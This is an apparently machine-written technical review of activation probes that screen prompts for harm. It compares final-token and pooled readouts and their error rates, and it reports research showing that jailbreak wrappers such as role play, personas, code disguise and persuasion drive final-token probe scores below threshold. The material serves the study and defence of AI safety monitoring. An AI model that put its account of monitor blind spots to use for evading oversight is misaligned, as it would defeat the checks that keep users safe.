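# Final-token and pooled readouts for detecting unsafe prompts in language models

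## What a probe reads and how its errors are counted

A probe is a small classifier that computes a score from the numbers a language model produces internally as it processes text. Developers use probes to screen users' prompts, and a high score can block the reply or send the prompt to a stronger check. The usual alternative is to have a second language model process the same text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this can double the cost of a service if the second model is as capable as the one it monitors. A probe reuses computation that the first model has to do anyway. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that this reduces the computation needed for monitoring by about six orders of magnitude.

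The model produces a vector for every token in the prompt, and a long prompt can have hundreds of thousands of tokens, but the probe must return one verdict. The readout is the rule for choosing which vectors to use and turning them into one number. Some readouts use only the last vector, some average all of them, and some score each vector as the model produces it.

### From prompt to hidden states

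Language models process text as tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually split into several. Chat software also wraps the user's text in a template, whose marker tokens show where the user's turn starts and ends and where the reply should begin. The last token of the full prompt therefore usually belongs to the template. Some probes, such as those in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), instead use the last token of the user's own message.

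The model processes the whole prompt in a single pass, called prefill, before it writes its first output token. Each token enters as a vector of d numbers, and each layer of the model adds something to it. *False Sense of Security* (2025) gives the update for token t at layer l as

h(t, l) = h(t, l − 1) + attention term + MLP term

The attention term brings in information from other positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term comes from a small neural network that processes each position separately. The result, h(t, l), is the hidden state, or activation, of token t at layer l. A prompt of T tokens yields a T × d matrix at every layer.

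McKenzie and colleagues probed Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so a 1,000-token prompt gives about 8.2 million numbers at each layer. They used only layer 31, which they chose after testing which layer best classified held-out training examples. Most probes use one layer, but using more can help. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) joined the states from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector, and their probe did consistently worse with fewer layers.

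Attention in these models is causal, so the hidden state at position t can depend only on tokens 1 to t. In the prompt "How do I kill a stalled process on my server?", the state at "kill" is the same as it would be if the prompt went on to name a person instead. Only the state at the last position can depend on the entire prompt. That makes it the natural choice for a probe that reads a single position, though it may not retain the information the probe needs.

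### The linear probe and its training

The most common probe is linear. It multiplies each of the d numbers in a hidden state h by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

s = w · h + b

The sum s is the logit. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), turns it into a value between 0 and 1, and the system flags the prompt if that value exceeds a threshold. Such a probe on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B has 8,193 parameters.

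To train the probe, a developer runs the language model on harmful and harmless prompts and stores the hidden states. The developer then adjusts the probe's weights w and bias b to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the predicted value moves away from the correct label. Training does not change the language model.

Each label applies to a whole prompt, without marking which tokens make it harmful. This is called multiple instance learning, in which labels are given to "bags" of instances rather than to individual instances. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) states the standard assumption that a bag is positive if at least one instance in it is. Prompts fit this assumption only loosely. It treats instances as unordered and independent, but each hidden state depends on all the tokens before it. A request can also be harmful as a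 whole without containing a single harmful word.

The missing token labels matter most to a probe that scores tokens one at a time. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues describe two texts that share a harmless opening, but only one later turns harmful. If every token gets its text's label, the opening is labelled harmful in one example and harmless in the other. Ordinary training then pushes the probe's score for the opening towards 0.5, even though nothing in the opening is harmful.

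### Transform, score, aggregate

Kramár and colleagues describe nearly all probe designs as three steps. First, a transformation acts on each token's hidden state separately. This may be a small neural network or may leave the state unchanged. A scoring step then turns each transformed vector into a number, or into several if the probe has several "heads". Finally, an aggregation step combines the token scores into a single score for the prompt. The common readouts differ mainly in this last step.

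| Readout | Treatment of the token scores |
|---|---|
| Final-token | Keeps the score at the last position and discards the rest |
| Mean pooling | Averages all scores with equal weight |
| Attention pooling | Averages the scores with weights that depend on a learned query vector |
| Max pooling | Keeps the highest score |
| Per-token monitoring | Compares each score, or a smoothed version of it, with the threshold as it arrives |

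Without smoothing, per-token monitoring reaches the same verdict as max pooling at the same threshold. It just reaches it sooner.

A probe can also use one readout in training and another in operation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained a probe on averaged hidden states, then scored every token at test time, smoothed the scores with a moving average and took the highest. Switching readouts can also make a probe worse. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a probe direction fitted at the last token did worse in every reported comparison when it was applied to all tokens and the highest score was used. The direction had not been fitted to hidden states at intermediate positions, which have a different mean and spread. The experiment doesn't show how well max pooling would work with weights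 trained on all positions.

### Pooling first or scoring first

A designer can score every token and combine the scores, or combine the hidden states into one vector and score that. Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification*, who classify brain scans from stacks of slices, call these orders prediction-aggregation and embedding-aggregation. For a linear score and a plain average the order makes no difference:

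w · (h₁ + … + h_T)/T + b = [(w · h₁ + b) + … + (w · h_T + b)]/T

The same holds for attention pooling, because its weights add up to one. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* averages hidden states, while *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) averages scores, but the two procedures return the same number given the same w and b. Scoring first lets a developer display the token scores as a heat map.

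When a probe uses a sigmoid, the result depends on whether it averages across tokens before or after applying it. Suppose four tokens have logits of 9, −1, −1 and −1. Their average is 1.5, and the sigmoid of 1.5 is 0.82. If the probe applies the sigmoid to each token first, the values are about 1.00, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.27, with an average of 0.45. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the prompt only if it averages the logits first. The results differ because the sigmoid caps each token's value at 1, however large its logit. The mean probe in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) avoids this cap by averaging logits.

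With a maximum, the order of pooling and scoring matters even when the score is linear. Suppose two tokens have hidden states (3, −3) and (−3, 3), and the probe has weights w = (1, 1) and b = 0. Each token scores 0, so the highest token score is 0. Taking the maximum of each coordinate first gives (3, 3), which scores 6. This vector combines the first coordinate of one token with the second coordinate of the other, and matches neither token's hidden state. With other weights, the pooled vector can score lower than every token.

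Researchers use "max pooling" for two different operations. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, means taking the highest token score, and so do McKenzie and colleagues. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, take the coordinate-wise maximum of transformed token vectors and then apply a linear classifier. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, also pool before they classify. Results can seem contradictory if readers overlook this difference. Doda's max pooling flagged every prompt in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, while Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that max pooling was the best readout on average. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained their classifier on the pooled vectors, whereas Doda reused a probe trained on final tokens. From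 here on, max pooling means the highest token score unless the text says otherwise.

### Recall, false positives and the area under the curve

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful prompts that a probe flags, and the false negative rate is the share it misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags, and precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. Lowering the threshold can raise recall and the false positive rate but cannot reduce either. Each threshold therefore has its own pair of these two rates, which *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) calls the operating point.

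The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing probes because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. But *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) warns that a single number doesn't show performance at low false positive rates, which are usually the ones of interest when the thing to detect is rare. A probe that catches no harmful prompts at false positive rates below 1% and all of them at higher rates still has an AUROC of 0.99, because rates below 1% take up only a hundredth of the horizontal axis.

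Two other measures focus on that region. Recall at a 1% false positive rate is the share of unsafe prompts the probe catches when the evaluator sets its threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless prompts. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that letting safety classifiers reason before they answered raised their overall accuracy but lowered their recall at strict thresholds. In their work on representation re-use, Cunningham and colleagues considered recall at any single false positive rate too noisy and instead used log-space AUROC, the area under the recall curve with the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale. Their scale ran from 0.1% to 10%, so rates between 0.1% and 1% filled half the axis. If a perfect probe scores 1 on this measure, the probe with an AUROC of 0.99 would score only 0.5.

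### Rare harm and the choice of threshold

Low false positive rates matter because harmful prompts are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and its probe has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The probe flags 95 harmful prompts and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only 0.94% of the 10,094 flagged prompts are harmful. For half of the flagged prompts to be harmful at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or roughly one harmless prompt in 10,500.

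AUROC is the same whether harm is common or rare, so it doesn't show how precision falls when harm is rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector has an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, 7.6% of its alerts would be correct if 2% of cases were attacks, and 0.4% would be if 0.1% were. To keep precision steady as harm becomes ten times rarer, the false positive rate has to fall about tenfold. In an example from *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a 1% false positive rate gives a precision of 47.6% when one case in 100 is an attack. When one in 1,000 is, the false positive rate has to fall to 0.1% to give a similar precision of 47.4%.

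Two readouts can also have equal AUROC and very different operating points. Suppose readout A ranks 94% of harmful prompts above every harmless one, but scores the other 6% no differently from harmless prompts. Its AUROC is 0.94 plus half of 0.06, or 0.97. Readout B ranks every harmful prompt above 97% of the harmless ones, but the remaining 3% of harmless prompts, perhaps questions about poisons or hacking, score higher still, so its AUROC is also 0.97. At a 1% false positive rate, A catches 94% of harmful prompts and B catches none.

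Real probes show milder versions of this gap. McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect high-stakes conversations. These averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on unfamiliar datasets, but the best of them caught only 43% of cases at a 1% false positive rate. A monitor in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.957 on one dataset, but its recall was 64% at a threshold certified for a 5% false positive rate.

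Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared readouts on prompts together with the model's replies. Their final-token probe and a probe that pools scores over a rolling window had almost the same AUROC, 0.972 and 0.971. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate on separate calibration data, recall was 73.7% for the final-token probe and 92.8% for the rolling one. On the test data, however, their false positive rates were 2.5% and 6.8%, so part of the rolling probe's extra recall came with extra false alarms. At those rates, the million prompts above would produce about 25,000 and 68,000 false alarms.

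A false positive rate also depends on which harmless prompts the evaluator counts. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), a linear probe whose threshold was set on alarming but harmless prompts flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues report separate rates for this reason. Their mean-pooled linear probe flagged 1.05% of short, ordinary prompts and 11.41% of hard negatives, which in their study are harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. When they choose a threshold, they weight error rates on ordinary traffic by 50, rates of missed attacks by 5 and false positive rates on hard negatives by 2.

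## Why the final prompt token can stand for the whole prompt

*False Sense of Security* follows several earlier papers in using the last token's state to represent the whole prompt, although for a 1,000-token prompt that state contains only a thousandth of the numbers the model produces at the probe's layer. The argument for this has three premises. Attention lets the last position draw on every token before it. The model generates the first token of its reply from the state at that position, so whatever shapes the reply should be present there. And states from different prompts are comparable if they always come from the same position.

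### Three tokens that researchers call "last"

Chat templates make "the last token" ambiguous. Suppose a user types "How do I pick a lock" and the template adds marker tokens before and after this text. A researcher can read the hidden state at "lock", read it at the end of the template, or give the model only the user's words.

| Position | Token found there | Text the state can depend on |
|---|---|---|
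| End of the request | The user's last word or punctuation mark | Opening markers and the request |
| End of the template | The same marker token in every prompt | Opening markers, the request and closing markers |
| End of the raw text | The user's last word or punctuation mark | The request alone |

The word "lock" has a different hidden state inside the template than outside it, because the opening markers come before it only inside the template.

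Final-token probes on chat models usually read the end of the chat template. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) does so to detect indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The exact position differs between models because their templates differ.

### Attending to a token is not keeping its information

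At the last position, each attention head compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector for every token in the prompt. It exponentiates the match scores and divides each result by the total, which gives weights that add up to one. The head outputs a weighted average of the tokens' "value" vectors.

Suppose 10 tokens in a 1,000-token prompt make up a harmful request. If an attention head's query matches every token equally well, the request gets 1% of the attention weight. If the request's tokens each score 5 higher than the others, each gets e⁵, or about 148, times as much weight as any other token. The request's share is then 1,484 / (1,484 + 990), or 60%. The last position can therefore recover a short passage from a long prompt, but only if some head's query matches that passage. Training a model to predict text favours heads that help predict the next token, which doesn't require a complete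 record of the prompt. The state at the last position also has a fixed number of coordinates, regardless of the prompt's length.

Mohammad's *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* suggests that information about harm reaches the last position. Mohammad measured how far the last token's state lies along a learned "harm direction" at each layer. The value rose steadily with depth for harmful prompts but stayed flat or fluctuated for harmless ones. A probe on an early layer may therefore read the last position before much of the signal has arrived. The signal can also fail to arrive, as in jailbreak prompts Doda found where a probe gave high scores to the tokens of the harmful request and a low score to the last token.

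### The state that starts the reply

The model computes the probabilities of its first output token from the last layer's state at the prompt's last token. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) uses these probabilities to estimate whether a model will refuse, without generating a full reply. It adds up the probabilities of the tokens that usually begin the model's refusals, such as "I" for Google's Gemma 2B, to get a total P. The "refusal metric" is the logit of P, or ln(P / (1 − P)), which is positive when P is above one half.

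This supports the second premise, but the signal it finds at the last position predicts the model's behaviour, and a request can be harmful even if the model won't refuse it. Suppose a model refuses 95% of the harmful prompts in a test set and 2% of the harmless ones. A probe that detects only whether the model will refuse would have a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%, and would look like a good detector of harm. A service most needs a probe for jailbreaks that succeed, but this probe's recall on them would be zero because the model doesn't refuse them.

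Some test sets cannot show whether a probe has learned to detect harm or expected refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* filters its validation and test data, removing harmful prompts with a negative refusal metric and harmless prompts with a positive one. This suits a study of refusal, but harm and expected refusal then coincide in every remaining prompt, so a probe would get the same results whichever of the two it had learned.

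### Harmfulness before the template, refusal after it

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the harmfulness signal from the refusal signal. They started from the observation that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template's closing tokens are missing. The last token of the request and the last token of the template can both attend to the whole request, so the model seems to compute part of its refusal on the tokens between them.

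Zhao and colleagues gave Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 plain requests, without jailbreak wrappers, and sorted them into four groups. Two groups held requests the models handled as intended, by refusing harmful ones and accepting harmless ones. The hidden states of these two groups served as reference clusters at each position. The other two groups held requests the models handled wrongly, and the researchers tested which reference cluster the hidden states of those requests were closer to.

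| Group | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The states grouped by harmfulness at the end of the request, but by what the model went on to do at the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues also examined the tokens just before the end of the request and the other template tokens after it. The last token of the request was the only position where both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in all three models. Moving the readout by a few tokens can therefore change what a probe learns.

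Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the clusters. A model may accept a harmful request because it has misclassified the request as harmless. The state at the end of the template would then fall among those of harmless requests even if it encoded harmfulness, because it would encode the wrong classification. To test this, they used steering, which adds a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model runs. They computed each direction as the difference between two cluster averages, using states at the end of the request for harmfulness and at the end of the template for refusal. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity of the two directions was only about 0.1, or an angle of about 84 degrees.

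Adding either direction to a harmless request can make the model refuse it, so refusals alone don't show what the directions represent. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No" without steering. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly" without steering. Either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

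The bomb example is the more informative of the two. If the refusal direction encoded harmfulness, adding it should have strengthened "Certainly". Instead, the model produced "No", which often begins a refusal but here meant that the request was harmless. When a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer, Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction mainly makes the model output words that mean refusal.

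The Latent Guard detector uses the signal at the end of the request, classifying a prompt by whether its state there is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. On harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter safety model. Fine-tuning the models to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harmfulness signal.

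A probe that reads the end of the request may still miss some jailbreaks. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families. Attacks that gave the model a persona lowered the refusal signal after the request but left the harmfulness signal at its end intact. Attacks that disguised the request as code lowered both. A probe's layer also affects how well it can distinguish harm from refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were most alike around layer 12 and furthest apart in layers 20 to 28.

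### SafeSwitch and its two probers

SafeSwitch is a safety system that treats harmfulness and compliance as separate questions. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) based it on an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, described in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*. They compared the model's hidden states for safe requests, harmful requests it refused and harmful requests it followed. They fitted one boundary between safe and unsafe requests and another between refused and followed ones. In deeper layers the two boundaries were nearly perpendicular.

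SafeSwitch accordingly has two small neural networks, which Han and colleagues call probers. The instruction prober estimates the probability that the request is harmful. The compliance prober estimates the probability that the model will follow it. Each takes a single vector from one layer as its input, and the system multiplies their outputs:

p(unsafe reply) = p(harmful request) × p(compliance)

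If the product of the harm and compliance scores exceeds 0.5, the system switches on a "refusal head", a set of extra weights in the model's output layer that makes an explained refusal more likely. Otherwise the model replies as usual. For example, scores of 0.9 for harm and 0.8 for compliance give 0.72, so the system intervenes. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.27, so the system leaves the model to refuse on its own. The rule is stricter than either prober alone, because two scores of 0.7 give only 0.49, which is below the threshold.

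Neither probability can exceed 1, so their product is never larger than the smaller of the two. If the instruction prober returns 0.5 or less, the refusal head stays off regardless of what the compliance prober returns. Doda describes SafeSwitch's first stage as a gate that reads the final prompt token, so the system depends on detecting harm at the position where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal dominates. Han and colleagues report that the probers achieve an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of over 90%, and that SafeSwitch reduces harmful outputs by over 80% on safety benchmarks. But Doda found that similar probes miss many harmful requests when a jailbreak wrapper surrounds them.

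A probe at the end of the template might still detect harm, despite the findings of Zhao and colleagues. Their clusters show which signal dominates the distances between states, but a trained probe can give weight to a weaker signal. It will learn to do so only if its training data includes harmful prompts that the model answers or harmless prompts that it refuses.

### Reading the same token in every prompt

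The third premise is that final-token states are comparable across prompts. At the end of the template, the token is the same in every prompt, so its vector is identical when it enters the model's first layer. Any later difference between two prompts at that position must have come through attention to earlier tokens. At the end of the raw text, the state also reflects whichever word comes last.

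Differences in final punctuation can badly mislead a probe. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) took harmful requests from the dataset AdvBench and harmless instructions from the dataset Alpaca. Every harmful request ended in a full stop, while almost none of the harmless instructions had any final punctuation. A classifier that checked only for final punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation from all prompts before fitting any probe.

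In their work on representation re-use, Cunningham and colleagues justify a fixed position by citing Bricken, Marcus and colleagues' earlier research on bioweapon classifiers, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. The support is indirect, because Bricken and colleagues didn't compare fixed positions with varying ones. They found that classifiers worked better when the prompts had the same speaker tags as the language model's training text. They also compared the last token with a coordinate-wise maximum over the prompt. The maximum did better on synthetic prompts, but not on prompts written by people, where the last token did better. They were unsure why, but suggested that the maximum may have overfitted to the synthetic training data.

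### Testing the template and the readout together

Llorente-Saguer tested how much the template matters in 12 small models (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters) from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families. Each family included a base model, an instruction-tuned model and an "abliterated" model, from which others had removed the refusal direction. Base models have no chat template, so the main experiment used raw text and took the coordinate-wise maximum of the hidden states.

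Llorente-Saguer fitted a linear direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and used a further 50 of each to choose the layer. The test set had 670 harmful prompts and 750 harmless ones, 250 of which came from XSTest and only look unsafe. Across the 12 models, the best method of fitting the direction had a mean AUROC of 0.982 and detected 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. A simpler method, which uses the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, had a mean AUROC 0.007 lower but detected 70.6% at the same false positive rate.

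A smaller experiment tested the last token on the four instruction-tuned models, with and without the template. These are the recall figures at a 1% false positive rate, with the main experiment's results for the same models:

| Model | Maximum, raw text | Last token, raw text | Last token, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 83.4% | 75.5% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 79.4% | 55.7% | 85.8% |
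| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7% | 74.5% | 96.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 76.6% | 71.7% | 91.9% |
| Mean | 81.3% | 69.3% | 90.8% |

The last token had the lowest recall in every model when the prompt was raw text and the highest when the prompt had a template. Adding the template raised its mean recall by 21.5 percentage points, but its AUROC only from 0.972 to 0.993. A comparison that doesn't specify whether the prompt had a template could therefore favour either readout.

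The results don't show that the last token beats the maximum in general, because the first and last columns of results differ in both readout and prompt format. When both readouts used the template, their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.990 for the maximum and 0.993 for the last token. The recall figures are also uncertain, because a 1% false positive rate allows only seven false alarms among 750 harmless prompts. In the main experiment, the 95% confidence interval for one model's recall ran from 45.5% to 84.0%.

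The template may help because it gives the probe a fixed token and gives the model a few more positions at which to process the request. It may also add a refusal signal. The test requests were plain, in English, and without jailbreak wrappers. Instruction-tuned models usually refuse such requests when they are harmful, so a probe that had learned to detect refusal would do well on them. Testing the last token on the abliterated models would help separate these explanations, but Llorente-Saguer tested those models only with the maximum over raw text. With that readout, each abliterated model's AUROC was within 0.007 of its instruction-tuned counterpart's, so the signal in the request itself doesn't depend on the refusal direction.

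The two readouts also seem to pick up different information. The directions fitted with them were about 73 degrees apart with the template and at the same layer. Llorente-Saguer then removed the last-token direction from the hidden states and fitted new probes. The last-token AUROC fell by between 0.19 and 0.40, while the AUROC for the maximum over raw text changed by at most 0.01. These results are consistent with harmfulness and refusal being separate signals, but Llorente-Saguer notes that the measurements can't show whether there are two signals or two views of the same signal. Part of the angle may come from the pooling, since a coordinate-wise maximum combines numbers from different tokens.

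On the same test set, Latent Guard had an AUROC of 0.959 but caught only 57.6% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 93.2% for Llama Guard 3. Latent Guard's large advantage in the tests by Zhao and colleagues was on persuasion attacks, which this set doesn't contain.

### Adding a question about harm

A developer can also change what the model has to predict at the last position. Cunningham and colleagues built a "suffix probe", which adds a question to the end of the conversation and reads the hidden state at the final token of the added text. In the suffix, they ask the model to review the conversation for information that could enable biological harm. They warn that such content may be buried in other text, presented as fiction or hidden behind code words, and ask the model not to be overzealous. They then give two possible answers and start the model's reply with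 "The dialog was", so the next words should state whether the conversation was harmful.

Adding a suffix that asks for a verdict on harm strengthens all three premises. The attention queries at the suffix tokens are computed from text about harm, so they are more likely to pick out the relevant passages. The model has to prepare a verdict at the last position instead of the start of an ordinary reply. The last token is also the same in every prompt, even when the user has already written the opening of the model's answer.

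The suffix comes after the user's tokens, so it can gather only information that their hidden states already contain. Its advantage is that it has dozens of tokens for gathering this information, and those near the end can use what earlier suffix tokens have gathered as well as the prompt.

The last token's hidden state must still be converted into a yes-or-no answer. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on it, and separately tested a version without a probe, which used the probability the model gave to the "harmful" answer. The probe can use any direction in the hidden state that separates the training examples, whether or not that direction affects the model's own answer. The suffix requires running the model on extra tokens, which a probe on the original prompt avoids.

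## Harmful requests that a final-token probe misses

A user can surround a harmful request with role play, invented rules or other text meant to make the model comply. The hidden state at the last token then depends on that text as well as on the request. Doda measured how often final-token probes miss such prompts, then looked for the cause in the size of the probe, the geometry of the hidden states and the token position the probe reads.

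### The same requests with and without a wrapper

Doda studied the instruction-tuned versions of three models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B. For Llama, Doda used the probe that Han and colleagues released with SafeSwitch, which keeps its refusal head off unless a probe detects a harmful request. For the other two models, Doda trained probes of the same design on the same data, a set of harmful and harmless prompts without jailbreak wrappers. Each probe takes the state at the final prompt token, compresses it to 64 numbers and flags the prompt if the resulting score reaches 0.5.

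The test requests came from SorryBench, a dataset for testing whether models refuse harmful requests. None of them appeared in the training data. Doda ran the probes on the plain requests and on the same requests inside jailbreak templates from HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on language models. The harmless prompts came from XSTest.

| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
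|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Wrapped harmful requests | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Out of 900 wrapped prompts, the Llama probe missed 250, the Mistral probe 118 and the OLMo3 probe 328. The same probes flagged at least 99.2% of the plain requests in AdvBench and at least 96.2% of those in HarmBench, so unfamiliar requests don't explain these misses.

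A lower threshold would catch more of the wrapped requests, but Doda points out that it would also flag more XSTest prompts, and the probes already flag about a quarter to a third of those. Doda reports the probes' results only at a threshold of 0.5, so it is unclear how bad this trade-off would be. XSTest is deliberately hard, so the false positive rate on ordinary traffic is probably much lower.

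Doda put harmful requests in the jailbreak templates but never harmless ones. The results therefore show how often the probes flag a harmful request in a template, but not whether the request or the template triggers the flag.

### A wider probe

A hidden state in these models has 4,096 coordinates. The probe's first layer multiplies it by a matrix W with 64 rows, and the rest of the probe uses only the 64 results. Any part of the hidden state that is perpendicular to all 64 rows has no effect on the score. If the probe misses jailbreaks because 64 numbers are too few, adding rows should help. Doda retrained the probes with up to 1,024 rows and measured the share of wrapped requests they flagged:

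| Rows in W | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| 128 | 74.3% | 83.1% | 58.2% |
| 256 | 75.8% | 90.4% | 54.6% |
| 512 | 76.3% | 91.9% | 56.2% |
| 1,024 | 78.0% | 87.6% | 55.7% |

The Llama probe improved slightly, the Mistral probe showed no steady trend, and the OLMo3 probe got worse. One would expect this if the training data were the limiting factor. A wider probe can use more directions in the hidden state, but training on plain prompts does not lead it to use the ones that matter for wrapped prompts.

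### How much of a direction the probe can read

Doda next asked whether wrapped requests differ from harmless prompts in ways the probe can read at all. For any direction d in the space of hidden states, "probe-visible energy" measures the part of d that lies in the space spanned by the rows of W:

E(d) = ‖Πd‖² / ‖d‖²

Here Πd is the projection of d onto that space. The energy is 1 if the probe can read all of d and 0 if it can read none of it. For example, if a probe reads only the first of two coordinates, the direction (0.6, 0.8) has an energy of 0.36.

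Doda computed four directions, each as the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of prompts, and measured their energy for the 64-row probes:

| Direction | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful minus harmless training prompts | 9.0% | 12.3% | 12.6% |
| Plain SorryBench requests minus XSTest prompts | 6.7% | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| Caught minus missed jailbreaks | 4.0% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
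| Missed jailbreaks minus harmless training prompts | 3.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% |

In every model, the missed-jailbreak direction has the smallest share of its energy in the subspace the probe uses, with 96% to 98% outside it. Even the training direction, which the probe was meant to learn, has about 90% of its energy outside, so chance is a fairer baseline. On average, a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains k/d of a random direction's energy, a formula Max Fomin uses for a similar measurement in *When Benchmarks Lie*. For 64 of 4,096 dimensions, this gives 1.6%. The share of energy inside the subspace is therefore about twice the chance level for the missed-jailbreak direction and six to eight times the chance level for the training direction.

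Energy is a squared quantity, so its square root measures how strongly a shift reaches the probe. A shift along the missed-jailbreak direction keeps 15% to 19% of its length after projection, roughly half the 30% to 35% kept by a shift along the training direction.

Doda also compared the direction from missed to caught jailbreaks with the training direction. Their cosine similarity was 0.32 to 0.39 in the full space and 0.68 to 0.78 in the part the probe can read. Doda concludes that the probe relies on something like a shortcut, catching a jailbreak only when the wrapper leaves its final state similar to that of a plain harmful prompt.

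These measurements call for caution because Doda sorted the jailbreaks by whether the probe caught them. Missed jailbreaks are the ones whose readable part looks harmless, so some of the low energy follows from the sorting. The sorting also guarantees that caught and missed jailbreaks differ in whatever raises the score. Measuring all the wrapped prompts together would avoid this problem.

Second, the missed-jailbreak direction comes from comparing wrapped harmful prompts with plain harmless ones, so it includes everything the wrapper adds, such as role play and extra length, along with any signal of harm. A good probe should ignore most of what the wrapper adds, so low energy isn't necessarily a defect.

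### Scores at the embedded request

Doda applied the same probes at every token of the missed jailbreaks to test whether the probes had missed them because they read only the final token. Doda searched each prompt for the token sequence of the original request and recorded the highest probe score within that sequence.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed jailbreaks | 250 | 118 | 328 |
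| Request located | 87 (34.8%) | 65 (55.1%) | 127 (38.7%) |
| Highest score on the request | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.946 |
| Score at the final token | 0.174 | 0.168 | 0.121 |

Every located request contained a token that the probe would have flagged. As a control, Doda ran the same comparison on 100 plain harmful requests per model. Their average score at the final token was still between 0.889 and 0.996, so the score doesn't normally drop sharply at the end of a harmful prompt. Doda interprets this to mean that the probe can detect the request where it occurs but can no longer detect evidence of it at the final token.

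The search located only 279 of the 696 missed requests, and Doda excluded the rest from this analysis. Matching can fail if a template rewrites or encodes the request, and a probe might also give such a request a low score. So the finding that every request was detectable may not hold for the other 60%.

The scores are also hard to compare because one is the highest of several tokens and the other comes from a single token. On harmless XSTest prompts, the Llama probe's highest score averaged 0.998, the same as on the located harmful requests, while its final-token score averaged 0.229. Harmless prompts therefore also produce, on average, a high score followed by a low final score. The probe was trained only on final-token states, so its scores on other tokens may mean little.

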